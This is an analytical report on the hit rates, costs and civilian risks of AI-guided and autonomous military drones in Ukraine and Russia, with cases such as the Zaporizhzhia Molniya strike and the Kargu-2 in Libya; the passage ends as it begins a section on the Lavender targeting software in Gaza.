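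Jajcay's records allow a rough check of the claim. If guidance had turned every sortie that his team lost to jamming or interference into a hit, the hit rate would have risen from 43 percent to 80 percent (43 + 31 + 3 + 3). That is roughly the most guidance could have achieved for his team, and it would have required a module that always locked on in time and never lost the target. A module that saved half of those sorties would have raised the rate to about 62 percent.

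A brigade that starts at 20 percent could gain more, especially if it loses more drones to jamming, so the company's figure isn't impossible. But it would require software that almost never fails, which soldiers would be unlikely to call raw. A large improvement that falls well short of 80 percent seems more plausible.

In a test that NPR watched in a field outside Kyiv, the drone locked on to a car that an employee was driving, then flew to it without the pilot's help. This shows only that the software can follow a moving car when the driver isn't trying to get away. The company's founder also told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". He can't have meant the hit rate, since going from 20 to 100 percent would be only a fivefold improvement.

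Armed forces are adopting AI-guided drones without waiting for better evidence. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* reported that Ukraine had codified the Kolibri 10 Advance, an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module. Codification is the official registration that lets the military order a product as regular equipment. By late October, according to NPR, dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis. Other manufacturers also sell guided drones, and Russia has its own, including some autonomous Molniya drones.

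Guidance has also spread to larger drones. In an interview with Ukrainska Pravda, *Every third sortie results in a hit* (2026), Pavlo Laktionov, deputy commander of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Brigade, calls guidance systems "a must-have" for drones that strike up to 200 kilometres away. He says that optical guidance, in which the drone flies itself to a target the operator has designated, already exists.

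Terminal guidance is well beyond trial use, but the available numbers don't show whether it is in mass use. The Council on Foreign Relations, cited in Defence Blog's *Cheap drones are beating Russia’s billion-dollar air defenses*, puts Ukraine's 2025 output of robotic and autonomous systems at about four million. Nobody has published how many of those had terminal guidance, and the dozens of units using it could be a small part of the army. A person still chooses the target in these Ukrainian systems, and full autonomy remains limited. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

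### Cost per hit for FPV drones

Jajcay estimates that the materials for one FPV sortie cost about $500. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) reports that a newer drone, the Vyriy 15, costs about the same and has AI terminal guidance. It has reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 kilometres away. So $500 is a reasonable estimate for the price of a basic drone, and guidance may no longer add much to it.

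At a hit rate of 20 percent, an army needs an average of five $500 drones for each hit, which costs $2,500. A guidance module adds about $70, raising the price of each drone to about $570. The module lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate above about 22.8 percent ($570 divided by $2,500).

More generally, suppose a drone costs d and hits with probability p, and a module costing m raises the probability to p′. The module lowers the cost per hit if

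p′ > p(1 + m/d).

Here m/d is 0.14, so the hit rate has to rise by 14 percent of its current value. For Jajcay's team, that means a rise from 43 to 49 percent.

| Hit rate | Cost per hit, basic drone ($500) | Cost per hit, guided drone ($570) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2,500 | $2,850 |
| 22.8% | $2,193 | $2,500 |
| 43% | $1,163 | $1,326 |
| 49% | $1,020 | $1,163 |
| 80% | $625 | $713 |

A guidance module can be very faulty and still be worth buying. Out of 100 basic drones with a 20 percent hit rate, 80 fail. The module needs to turn only about three of those 80 failures into hits, and it could lose its target on the other 77. This assumes that it never spoils any of the 20 attacks that the pilot would have completed alone. If it spoiled two of them, it would need to turn about five failures into hits.

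For an AI guidance module to pay for itself, Jajcay's team would have needed about six more hits per 100 sorties. The team lost 31 sorties per 100 to enemy jamming, so a module that turned one in five of those into hits would have been enough.

This makes the dispute between The Fourth Law and the soldiers much less important to a buyer. If the module raises the hit rate from 20 percent to only 30, rather than 80, the company has exaggerated enormously, but the cost per hit still falls from $2,500 to $1,900. The army can therefore be right to order the module even if the soldiers are right that it is raw.

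These calculations leave out the crew's time, and counting it would also favour guidance. In good conditions, the team took about 15 minutes from a request to a strike. That is 75 minutes per hit at a hit rate of 20 percent, and less than 40 minutes at 40 percent. The calculations also leave out drones that never take off. If a quarter of all drones were useless, even for spare parts, each launch would cost $667, and the team's cost per hit would rise from $1,163 to about $1,550.

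An army can also avoid jamming by controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable. In 2025, a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one of similar range, so it would need twice the hit rate to match the cost per hit. That is feasible for a unit with a 20 percent hit rate, but a unit at 43 percent would have to reach 86 percent, which is more than Jajcay's team could have reached by eliminating all jamming and interference. The cables also snag on obstacles and were in short supply, and several operators Jajcay spoke to refused to use them when they had the choice.

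A mortar shell costs less than $100, so mortars are cheaper per hit than the team's drones if at least one shell in 11 hits. Jajcay doesn't give a hit rate for mortars, but he says a well-trained crew can reliably put rounds on a target in less than five minutes, in the dark and under jamming. He doesn't remember striking anything out of mortar range.

The cost per strike is highest if one counts only the strikes that nothing else could have carried out. At most one sortie in ten achieved such a strike, so each cost at least $5,000. Destroying a tank would justify that many times over, but it is a lot to pay for hitting a lorry that has already burned out.

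### Long-range drones

Ukraine's one-way attack drones fail much more often than its FPV drones, at least against defended targets. RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) reports, from interviews with Ukrainian officers, that around 10 drones in a salvo of 100 to 150 reach a defended target. Each drone costs between $20,000 and $80,000. Those that arrive carry small warheads and often do negligible damage that Russia can quickly repair. According to data from the Ukrainian armed forces, less than 10 percent of munitions overall reached a target, and even fewer had any effect.

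In the cheapest case, a salvo of 100 drones at $20,000 each costs $2 million, or $200,000 for each drone that arrives. In the most expensive, 150 drones at $80,000 each cost $12 million, or $1.2 million per arrival. This seems like very poor value, given how little damage a single drone often does.

Yet *Precise mass in action* (Plichta, 2025) finds that Ukraine's one-way drone attacks on Russian military and industrial sites did severe harm to Russia. The study covers attacks between June 2022 and January 2025 and draws on reports by journalists and independent researchers. In a summary republished by Asia Times, Plichta cites independent estimates that damage to oil facilities from late 2024 to early 2025 could have cost Russia more than $700 million. NATO officials said that strikes in the first months of 2024 temporarily halted about 15 percent of Russia's refining capacity.

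That $700 million would buy 8,750 drones even at $80,000 each. Ukraine launched just over 1,000 long-range drones in August 2024, so 8,750 would last more than eight months at that rate. The comparison is crude, because the rate was rising and Ukraine doesn't gain the money Russia loses. But the drones may well have cost less than the damage they did to oil facilities alone.

Plichta and RUSI don't really disagree. Russia is too big to defend everywhere, so Ukraine can attack undefended sites, particularly ones with fuel or sensitive equipment, where a small explosion can cause a large fire. The figure of 10 drones per salvo applies to targets that Russia has chosen to protect. An average over the whole campaign would therefore depend heavily on which targets Ukraine picked.

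A drone that Russia shoots down can also be useful. To hit a well-defended site, Ukraine has often had to send more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the air defences before launching cruise missiles or larger drones. The threat has also kept Russia from using some of its defences elsewhere, such as the Pantsir air defence systems it put on Moscow rooftops in early 2023. An interception can also cost more than the drone, as in Defence Blog's example of a $300,000 Pantsir missile destroying a $50,000 drone. For these drones, the cost per hit therefore leaves out part of what the army gets for its money.

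More recent figures are higher. According to Defence Blog, a Ukrainian officer in the long-range drone programme said in 2026 that 20 to 30 percent of the drones get past Russian air defences. Launches grew to about 7,000 in March 2026. Strikes had forced nearly all major refineries in central Russia to stop or reduce production, and Russia's monthly diesel output had fallen from 7.5 million to 5.9 million tonnes.

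It is unclear how much of the increase is real. Getting past air defences is easier than hitting a target, and the officer helps run the programme he was describing. Russia may also have been running short of interceptors, since RUSI found in 2025 that it was firing them faster than it could make them. Defence Blog wrongly estimates that 1,800 to 2,700 drones hit their targets in May 2026. It gets this range by taking 20 to 30 percent of the 8,973 drones that Russia claimed to have intercepted that month, but a drone that was really intercepted didn't hit its target. The percentage should apply to launches, which the calculation doesn't include.

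A drone's success rate can change quickly. Fire Point says its FP-1 long-range drone started with a success rate of about 70 percent. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a long, steep decline after that, followed by signs of a recovery in mid-2026.

Russia's long-range drones don't do much better. In December 2025, hits amounted to 17 percent of all the Shahed-type drones Russia launched, including decoys, and 28 percent of those built to strike, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. The overall rate fell to 5 percent in some attacks, especially large ones and those deep into Ukraine, but was 40 to 50 percent in some attacks with 100 to 200 drones a day.

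CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates the price of a Shahed at $35,000, while UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone Revolution Is Forcing Europe to Rethink the Economics of War* gives a range of $35,000 to $60,000.

| Drones | What counts as success | Success rate | Price per drone | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian, 2025 | Reaching a defended target | 7–10% | $20,000–80,000 | $200,000–1.2 million |
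| Ukrainian, 2026 | Getting past air defences | 20–30% | $20,000–100,000 | $67,000–500,000 |
| Russian strike drones, December 2025 | Hitting a target | 28% | $35,000–60,000 | $124,000–213,000 |

The rows show that both sides have kept launching expensive drones in large numbers even though most of them fail. They aren't a ranking of the two armies, because they count different things and the Russian figure leaves out the cost of decoys.

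Ukraine's experience with GMLRS guided rockets, a conventional weapon, suggests that waiting for a more reliable weapon might not help. In 2022, close to 70 percent of the rockets hit their targets. As Russian air defences got better at tracking and shooting them down, the rate fell to around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often to about 8 percent in 2025, according to Ukrainian military data that RUSI obtained. With good intelligence and the right mix of weapons, Ukraine could bring the rate back up, but this took time and ruled out many targets. The rockets hadn't become worse, but reliability in war depends on what the enemy does, so a test from two years ago may be a poor guide to a weapon's performance today.

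### Why units accept the failures

Jamming is the most direct reason to adopt AI guidance. Jajcay writes that FPV operations were "effectively impossible" when enemy jammers were running. A guided drone that hits one time in four is better than that, though it compares poorly with a mortar that has plenty of shells.

A shell can cost less than $100, but Ukraine was short of shells for much of the war. According to UNITED24 Media, it turned to FPV drones on a large scale during severe artillery shortages in late 2023. Political changes in Washington later interrupted American military aid, which made it hard to plan around foreign weapons. Watling (2025) argues in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that Ukraine invested heavily in drones because they worked and it could make them itself.

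Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because Jajcay's team mostly attacked targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. He presumes that his commanders used the drones because they had them. They weren't paying for them, and they were thinking about the immediate mission. An officer who gets drones for free has no need to work out the cost per hit, so he can use unreliable ones as readily as an officer who has no alternative.

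Good pilots are also scarce. The standard Ukrainian course lasts about five weeks, but becoming highly proficient can take months. Most of the pilots Jajcay met had learned on the job. According to Watling, Russia also hunts for pilots and tries to push them back from the front. AI guidance makes the hardest part of the flight easier, so a mediocre pilot can hit more often and a good one can hit from further away.

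Terminal guidance doesn't let one pilot fly several drones at once, however, because someone still has to fly each drone to the area, find a target and lock on. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a guest commentary, identifies human attention as the limit on how many drones an army can use and proposes that one operator control several. An army short of pilots therefore has reason to buy terminal guidance now and to want more autonomy later.

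Not every unit is short of pilots. Laktionov told Ukrainska Pravda that his brigade had enough pilots for the mid-range drones it was receiving, but lacked drones. About one in three of its sorties ended in an effective hit. He added that even a drone that only reaches the target area puts pressure on the Russians, because their air defences have to respond.

Ukraine accepts unreliable drones because it fears losing the war. It has too few recruits, and its drones have made a belt about 30 kilometres deep along the front extremely dangerous for Russian troops. The introduction to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* lists survival, autonomy and ethics as things a country at war has to balance. A government with more to lose values each hit more, so it can accept a lower hit rate.

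But soldiers under this pressure still reject some equipment. Laktionov says that his brigade checks everything it receives and rejects drones if the manufacturer doesn't fix certain faults. He rates the overall quality as "satisfactory plus". His brigade tolerates two out of three sorties failing, partly because of the enemy, but not defects that the manufacturer could repair. The best companies work closely with one or two units and change their products quickly, often in time for the next delivery.

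Relying on drones can also weaken an army in ways that cost per hit doesn't measure. Watling argues that Ukraine has used them to make up for shortages of soldiers and other weapons, and that this has made its defence more brittle. As Ukraine used a narrower variety of weapons, Russia had fewer problems to solve, and it copied many of Ukraine's drone tactics. Each purchase may have been sensible even if the army ended up depending too much on one kind of weapon.

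### Gaps in the figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from combatants or their suppliers. A manufacturer wants to report a high hit rate, as does a brigade that hopes to receive more drones, but an officer asking Western governments for better missiles might prefer to stress how few drones get through. Jajcay had less to gain than most and defined a hit most clearly, but he recorded the results of only one team in one sector, mostly before AI guidance was common.

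Counting hits also exaggerates what the attacker achieves. Laktionov distinguishes between a target that is "hit", which the enemy may be able to repair, and one that is "destroyed". If two drones strike the same lorry, that counts as two hits, but the enemy has lost only one lorry. If a mortar had already wrecked it, the drones may have achieved nothing. The cost of destroying a working vehicle is therefore higher than the cost per hit, and Jajcay's account suggests it can be much higher.

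Nobody appears to have published a comparison in which the same crews flew drones with and without AI guidance, against similar targets, in the same weeks. That would be the best evidence of how much guidance helps. Without it, if a brigade's hit rate rises after it adopts guidance, the cause could be the guidance, better pilots, or a Russian unit with fewer jammers moving in across the line. Crews who know that the software loses targets under trees may also save it for vehicles in the open, which would raise the hit rate of guided drones without making the software any better.

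The most serious omission from these records is how many drones missed their targets and hit a civilian's car, a house or the attacker's own soldiers. The records give a fairly good idea of how often drones fail, but almost none of how often the failures hurt someone other than the enemy. An army can therefore calculate whether a $70 module is worth buying without knowing whether the module has made such accidents more common.

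## Evidence from drone wreckage and parts: autonomous strikes and how the technology spreads

People killed by failed drones rarely appear in strike records, but wreckage sometimes shows what kind of weapon killed them and where its parts came from.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage believe that software was guiding the drone without a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

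### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* traces the design to volunteers who built it in garages from foam and plywood. Reports of its use in battle began in May 2024, and the Russian state later paid for mass production. An ordinary Molniya is semi-autonomous, with terminal guidance. Its software follows whatever moves and stands out from the background, without recognising what the object is.

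The drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly flew towards a petrol station that its operators had programmed as its destination, keeping on course by comparing the ground below with stored images. Near the station, its software searched for types of object that its makers had trained it to recognise, and most likely picked the propane tanks. The drone never reached them because, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a building near the station.

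The drone failed to reach its target, but bystanders bore most of the harm because it was armed and came down in a city. Reaching the tanks might have been worse for people nearby, since propane can explode. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming autonomous drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. Poor steering may have determined which civilians died, but the danger to civilians came mostly from the operators' decision to attack a petrol station, which a perfectly reliable drone would also have carried out.

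### How investigators inferred autonomy

*NYT* (2026), a summary of the case by the independent Russian news site Meduza, lists the evidence. The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal. Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials say its contents were not encrypted, so they could view the terrain images and see from the code what kinds of target the software could recognise.

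The table compares these findings with three explanations.

| Finding | A pilot flew it by radio | It flew to fixed coordinates | Software picked the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna and no radio signal | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
| Jetson Orin module | Fits, if the drone had terminal guidance | Fits, if the module only navigated | Fits |
| Stored terrain images | Fits, as a backup for navigation | Fits | Fits |
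| Code for recognising types of target | Fits, as an aid to the pilot | Fits poorly | Fits |

The missing antenna rules out a pilot controlling the drone by radio, but a drone flying to preset coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either. Only the code makes it unlikely that the drone was flying to preset coordinates. CSIS similarly warns that finding the parts that AI needs doesn't confirm that a drone operated autonomously.

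The code shows the software's capabilities, but not what it did in the last seconds of this flight. The drone hit a wall first, so nobody saw it strike a tank. New York Times reporters photographed the modules inside two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Readers depend on Ukrainian officials, who have an obvious interest in the case, for the contents of the code. Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. This version of the Molniya can probably pick its own target, and it is reasonable to infer, though not proven, that it did so on 6 July.

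Whether the drone was "autonomous" is also debatable, since people had already chosen the petrol station. A lawyer could argue that the tanks and pumps at one station are a specific group of targets selected by the operators, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American directive. It fits the Red Cross definition of autonomous more clearly, because it would attack whatever matched a stored profile of a propane tank.

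### The "first documented case"

People had reported autonomous attacks before, but Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. She called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with such AI.

The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that Ukrainian forces tested ten autonomous drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). He says the drones cut their radio links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Ukraine has not confirmed this, and the reported dead were not civilians.

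Russia's V2U drone is a closer precedent. CSIS describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, flew in a circle and then attacked together. CSIS infers that the drones chose their own targets. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had mobile-network modems, so an operator may have been able to direct the group in May. The V2Us intercepted that October and November had no modem. CSIS says that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties, so such drones may have killed civilians before Zaporizhzhia, even if that is the first well-documented case.

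### How widely Russia was using these drones

Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote that Russia had begun deploying the autonomous Molniya "en masse" in Zaporizhzhia. Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, also quotes his warning that a drone detector "no longer saves you". Many detectors pick up radio signals, and this drone doesn't send any.

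Other figures suggest the numbers were still small. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Russia was testing the drones and typically launched up to ten of them at various times of day. If that means ten a day, it comes to about 300 a month. NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* reports that Beskrestnov said on 7 July that Ukraine was shooting down 30,000 Molniyas a month. The autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia would then equal about 1 percent of that number, although the larger figure covers the whole front.

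Beskrestnov also said that Russia was putting AI on regular Molniyas on every front. That doesn't necessarily mean the drones chose their own targets, because CSIS found that every mass-produced Molniya already had basic AI for terminal guidance. In early July, the version without an antenna was probably between trial and regular use.

The drone appeals to Russia's military because it has no control link to jam, so Ukraine has to shoot it down, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected—so Ukraine shot it down* (2026) explains. Russia also doesn't have to put a pilot within Ukraine's reach.

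### Whether such weapons could be safer

The Red Cross and human rights groups strongly oppose AI weapons that work without a human in the loop. According to Kramer, they argue that such weapons leave robots to interpret the law on who and what is a legitimate target. The weapons may also be more likely to mistake civilians for combatants.

Some experts think militaries should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons. An artillery shell can't detect what it is about to hit, whereas an AI drone with a camera can check its target first, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. This is a fairly strong argument for using AI drones instead of unguided bombs, but a weaker one for using them instead of piloted drones, since a pilot can also look before striking.

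A drone's image recognition protects people only if its makers use it for that, for example by programming the drone to abort when its camera shows people near the target. Nobody has reported such a feature in the Molniya. Its makers reportedly trained it to find propane tanks, so fewer recognition errors would make it better at blowing up petrol stations.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known earlier claim of an autonomous attack comes from the UN report submitted with the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The report described how forces allied to the Tripoli government, with Turkish support, attacked the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. One of their weapons was the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. It can steer itself using machine vision, or a pilot can fly it.

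The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" the retreating forces. The word "or" leaves it unclear which weapons attacked, and "remotely engaged" could describe a piloted attack. The panel added that operators had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack without a data link, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

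ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case, notes that the panel didn't say outright that unsupervised machines had killed anyone. The panel reported only that Haftar's forces had suffered "significant casualties" from drones and autonomous weapons together. News outlets treated this as a possible first killing by an autonomous weapon, and Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also calls it a possible use of one.

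Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) cites Turkish military sources who said that Turkey's allies had used the Kargu-2 in Libya several times, but denied that anyone had let it select targets with AI. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied it, saying that the Turkish armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order (TurDef, *Demir Denies UN Report*). These denials are no easier to verify than the original claim, which the panel based on confidential sources.

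*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains why it is so hard to establish whether a drone attacked autonomously. An autonomous drone looks exactly like a piloted one from the ground, and a manufacturer's boasts about AI are poor evidence of what its product can do. Even an intact Kargu-2 might not settle the question, since the same drone can operate autonomously or under a pilot's control.

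In the Zaporizhzhia case, investigators could rule out a radio pilot because the drones had no antenna. They couldn't do this with a drone that an operator can switch between piloted and autonomous flight. Such drones are also in use in Ukraine. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes one, the Bumblebee, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. According to Small Wars Journal, drones without a data link may also leave no video or operator's log. Counts based on wreckage therefore probably understate the number of autonomous attacks, mainly because they miss attacks by drones that can also fly with a pilot.

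### Civilian parts and free software

Nvidia sells the Jetson Orin to students, developers and start-ups. The company doesn't sell it in Russia, but told Kramer that resellers make it widely available, and told Gizmodo that it can't track products after selling them. The circuit board that held the chip in the Zaporizhzhia drone was stamped "Made in China."

Ukraine has found the same computer in quite different weapons. Its military intelligence service announced on 12 August 2026 that it had found one in Russia's new S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile. Markings showed that the module dated from March 2025, according to The Insider, so it went from factory to wreckage in at most 17 months, despite export restrictions already in force. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes another in a one-way attack drone, where it reportedly worked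 with a camera to guide the final approach. The V2U also has one, but nobody has shown that all these weapons choose their own targets.

CSIS made a broader count from a Ukrainian military intelligence database, which listed more than 5,350 electronic components from Russian weapons in January 2026. It found 705 drone parts that could support AI.

| Type of part | Number | Share from American companies |
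|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | About 57% |
| Memory units | 122 | About 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | About 38% |

Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the 705 parts. The count goes by the manufacturer's headquarters, so it leaves out China's role as a route to Russia. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign parts in Russian weapons arrive through China. The count also includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so it doesn't show how many drones used AI.

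The software is easy to get as well. The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, an object-recognition network that anyone can download. Its makers would still have to train the network on pictures of their targets. The drone expert Vadym Kushnikov told Kramer that the makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone trained theirs in virtual reality. Once the network is trained, copying the software to another drone costs almost nothing.

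An army can therefore add guidance to weapons it already has, using retrofit kits such as The Fourth Law's guidance module. According to Small Wars Journal, most military institutions set rules for a weapon, buy it and then maintain it for years. They aren't used to a weapon that gains major new abilities from a software update a week later.

### The Shahed design and cartel drones

Whole designs spread too. Iran first supplied Russia with finished Shahed-131 and Shahed-136 one-way attack drones, then with the expertise to make them. Russian engineers gave their version, the Geran, better navigation and resistance to jamming, and added AI guidance to some of the drones. CSIS cites reports that Iran itself used Russian-built Geran-2s against the United Arab Emirates in 2026.

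The United States also copied the Shahed-136. The Arizona company SpektreWorks modelled its LUCAS drone on it, and US Central Command announced in December 2025 that it had stationed a squadron of LUCAS drones in the Middle East. So three countries have adopted a type of drone that usually fails to hit its target when Russia uses it.

A basic Shahed only flies to preset coordinates, so its spread isn't the same as the spread of autonomy. Its appeal comes from its range and low price. But once a country makes thousands of Shaheds, it can add a camera and a Jetson Orin computer to some of them.

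Criminal groups have adopted drones quickly without any such software. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. People piloted these drones. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones, but attacks were already increasing before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill has spread from war zones so far, but AI has not.

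The cartel figures therefore show how quickly an armed group can adopt cheap drones, but not whether it would accept unreliable autonomous ones. A cartel that has good pilots and faces little jamming may have no use for them.

### Two theories of diffusion

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argued that who adopts a military innovation depends mainly on how much each unit costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it well. Few countries can afford aircraft carriers, for example. Suicide bombing is cheap, but older militant groups with settled ways of fighting adopted it more slowly than newer groups.

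Cost is a small barrier to the spread of autonomous drones. An early Molniya drone cost about $300, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 but only some 400 Lancets. An autonomous version would need a computer that adds a few hundred dollars to the price, which almost any army could afford.

Organisation seems to have mattered more. CSIS found that many Russian commanders were slow to adapt to drones and that volunteers did much of the early work. One volunteer project, Archangel, opened training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and trained thousands of people, usually in two- to three-month courses. The defence ministry then copied this approach. In August 2024 it founded Rubicon, a drone unit that fights and teaches, and in 2025 it created a separate branch for unmanned systems. This supports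 Horowitz, though Russia reorganised faster than its early performance suggested it would.

Ukraine can buy the same chips as Russia, but in *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling*, Beskrestnov says that Ukraine has prototypes of drones like the V2U and hasn't managed to mass-produce them. The price of parts can't easily explain that gap. Organisation might explain it, but so might policy, since Ukraine officially doesn't field weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. Beskrestnov also has a reason to stress the gap if he wants Ukraine to move faster.

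Autonomy could change how Horowitz's theory applies to drones. Piloted drones require trained pilots in every unit, while autonomous ones need skilled people mostly at the workshop that trains the software. Once the software is trained, even a badly organised army could launch the drones, though it is less certain that they would hit useful targets.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli were more doubtful that drone technology spreads easily. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argued that advanced drones are hard to develop and that using them well takes skilled people, communications networks and other support. In a 2019 article on China, they added that modern weapons have become so complex that a country can no longer reproduce them just by stealing or copying a design.

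Russia's more ambitious projects fit their argument well. In 2021, the drone maker Kronshtadt presented Grom, an aircraft that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. CSIS found no evidence that Russia has ever fielded such a swarm, and by August 2025 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Even the simple drones depend on foreign chips that Russia can't make itself. Russia has learned to assemble and use the technology, which is easier than learning to produce all of it.

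But the Molniya came from garages, so Gilli and Gilli's argument applies much less to simple drones. One reason is that the barriers they describe are to using drones *effectively*. It is very hard to make a drone that can find its way through a city, avoid buildings, tell a military lorry from a bus and call off an attack when people appear, but easier to make one that flies to a petrol station and looks for propane tanks, particularly if its makers accept that it may hit a wall. More countries and groups can therefore make an autonomous weapon if its users will tolerate more error.

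### Why an army might use an unfinished weapon

Developers can't reproduce a war on a test range because they don't know exactly how the enemy will jam the drone, hide vehicles or shoot back, and these tactics change every few weeks. Launching a drone against the enemy gives developers some of this information and may also do damage.

The decision rule from earlier, pV − c − qH, leaves out this benefit. If I is the value of what the army learns from a launch, the launch is worth

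pV − c − qH + I.

Suppose a prototype drone costs 5 units and succeeds 2 times in 100 against targets worth 100 units, and the army bears none of the harm to bystanders. Leaving aside what the army learns, each launch loses 3 units on average (0.02 × 100 − 5), so a hundred launches lose 300. But if developers learn enough from those launches to raise the success rate by one percentage point, and the army later launches 10,000 improved drones, the improvement is worth 0.01 × 100 × 10,000 = 10,000 units, far more than the 300 lost in testing.

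The V2U seems to have developed this way. Its makers used it in combat with a modem in mid-2025 and without one by the autumn. The Molniya followed a similar path, and CSIS concludes that Russia tends to finance and mass-produce a drone only after it has proved itself in battle. If so, poor reliability limits deployment in Russia mainly when the army decides whether to buy in bulk, and does little to prevent the first few hundred launches.

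Kramer reports that nobody knows why Russia tested its autonomous drones on petrol stations. They may have been convenient targets, though this is only a guess. Petrol stations stay in the same place, and their tanks probably look much the same from one station to the next. A burning station is also likely to appear in the local news, which would help the drone's makers learn whether it worked, since a drone without an antenna can't send back video. The choice doesn't seem to have been unique to Zaporizhzhia. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Russia used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

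Testing in combat has risks for the army too. Some of the Molniyas failed to explode, so Ukraine could read their code. Knowing what the software looks for may help Ukraine build decoys or hide the real targets. A developer who feared this would test fewer drones or encrypt their computers, but Russia apparently did not even encrypt them.

Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) calls Ukraine a "live-fire lab" where officials, arms makers, programmers and investors try out partly automated weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in July that Ukraine had tested a drone system in occupied Crimea that selects its own targets. Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths from those attacks.

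The value of a test also depends on what the army measures. When a drone's approach to a target fails, developers can learn that the software needs to handle buildings better. They are much less likely to learn whether the drone killed bystanders, and an army that doesn't count those deaths may approve the drone for mass production without asking how often they happen.

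## Targeting software used with known error rates in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly measured how often its targeting software marked the wrong people, and used the software anyway. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, bases this account on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom it quotes anonymously. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel.

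### How Lavender marked people

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned from data on known militants which features they tended to share, then looked for those features in surveillance data on the rest of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents. The features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

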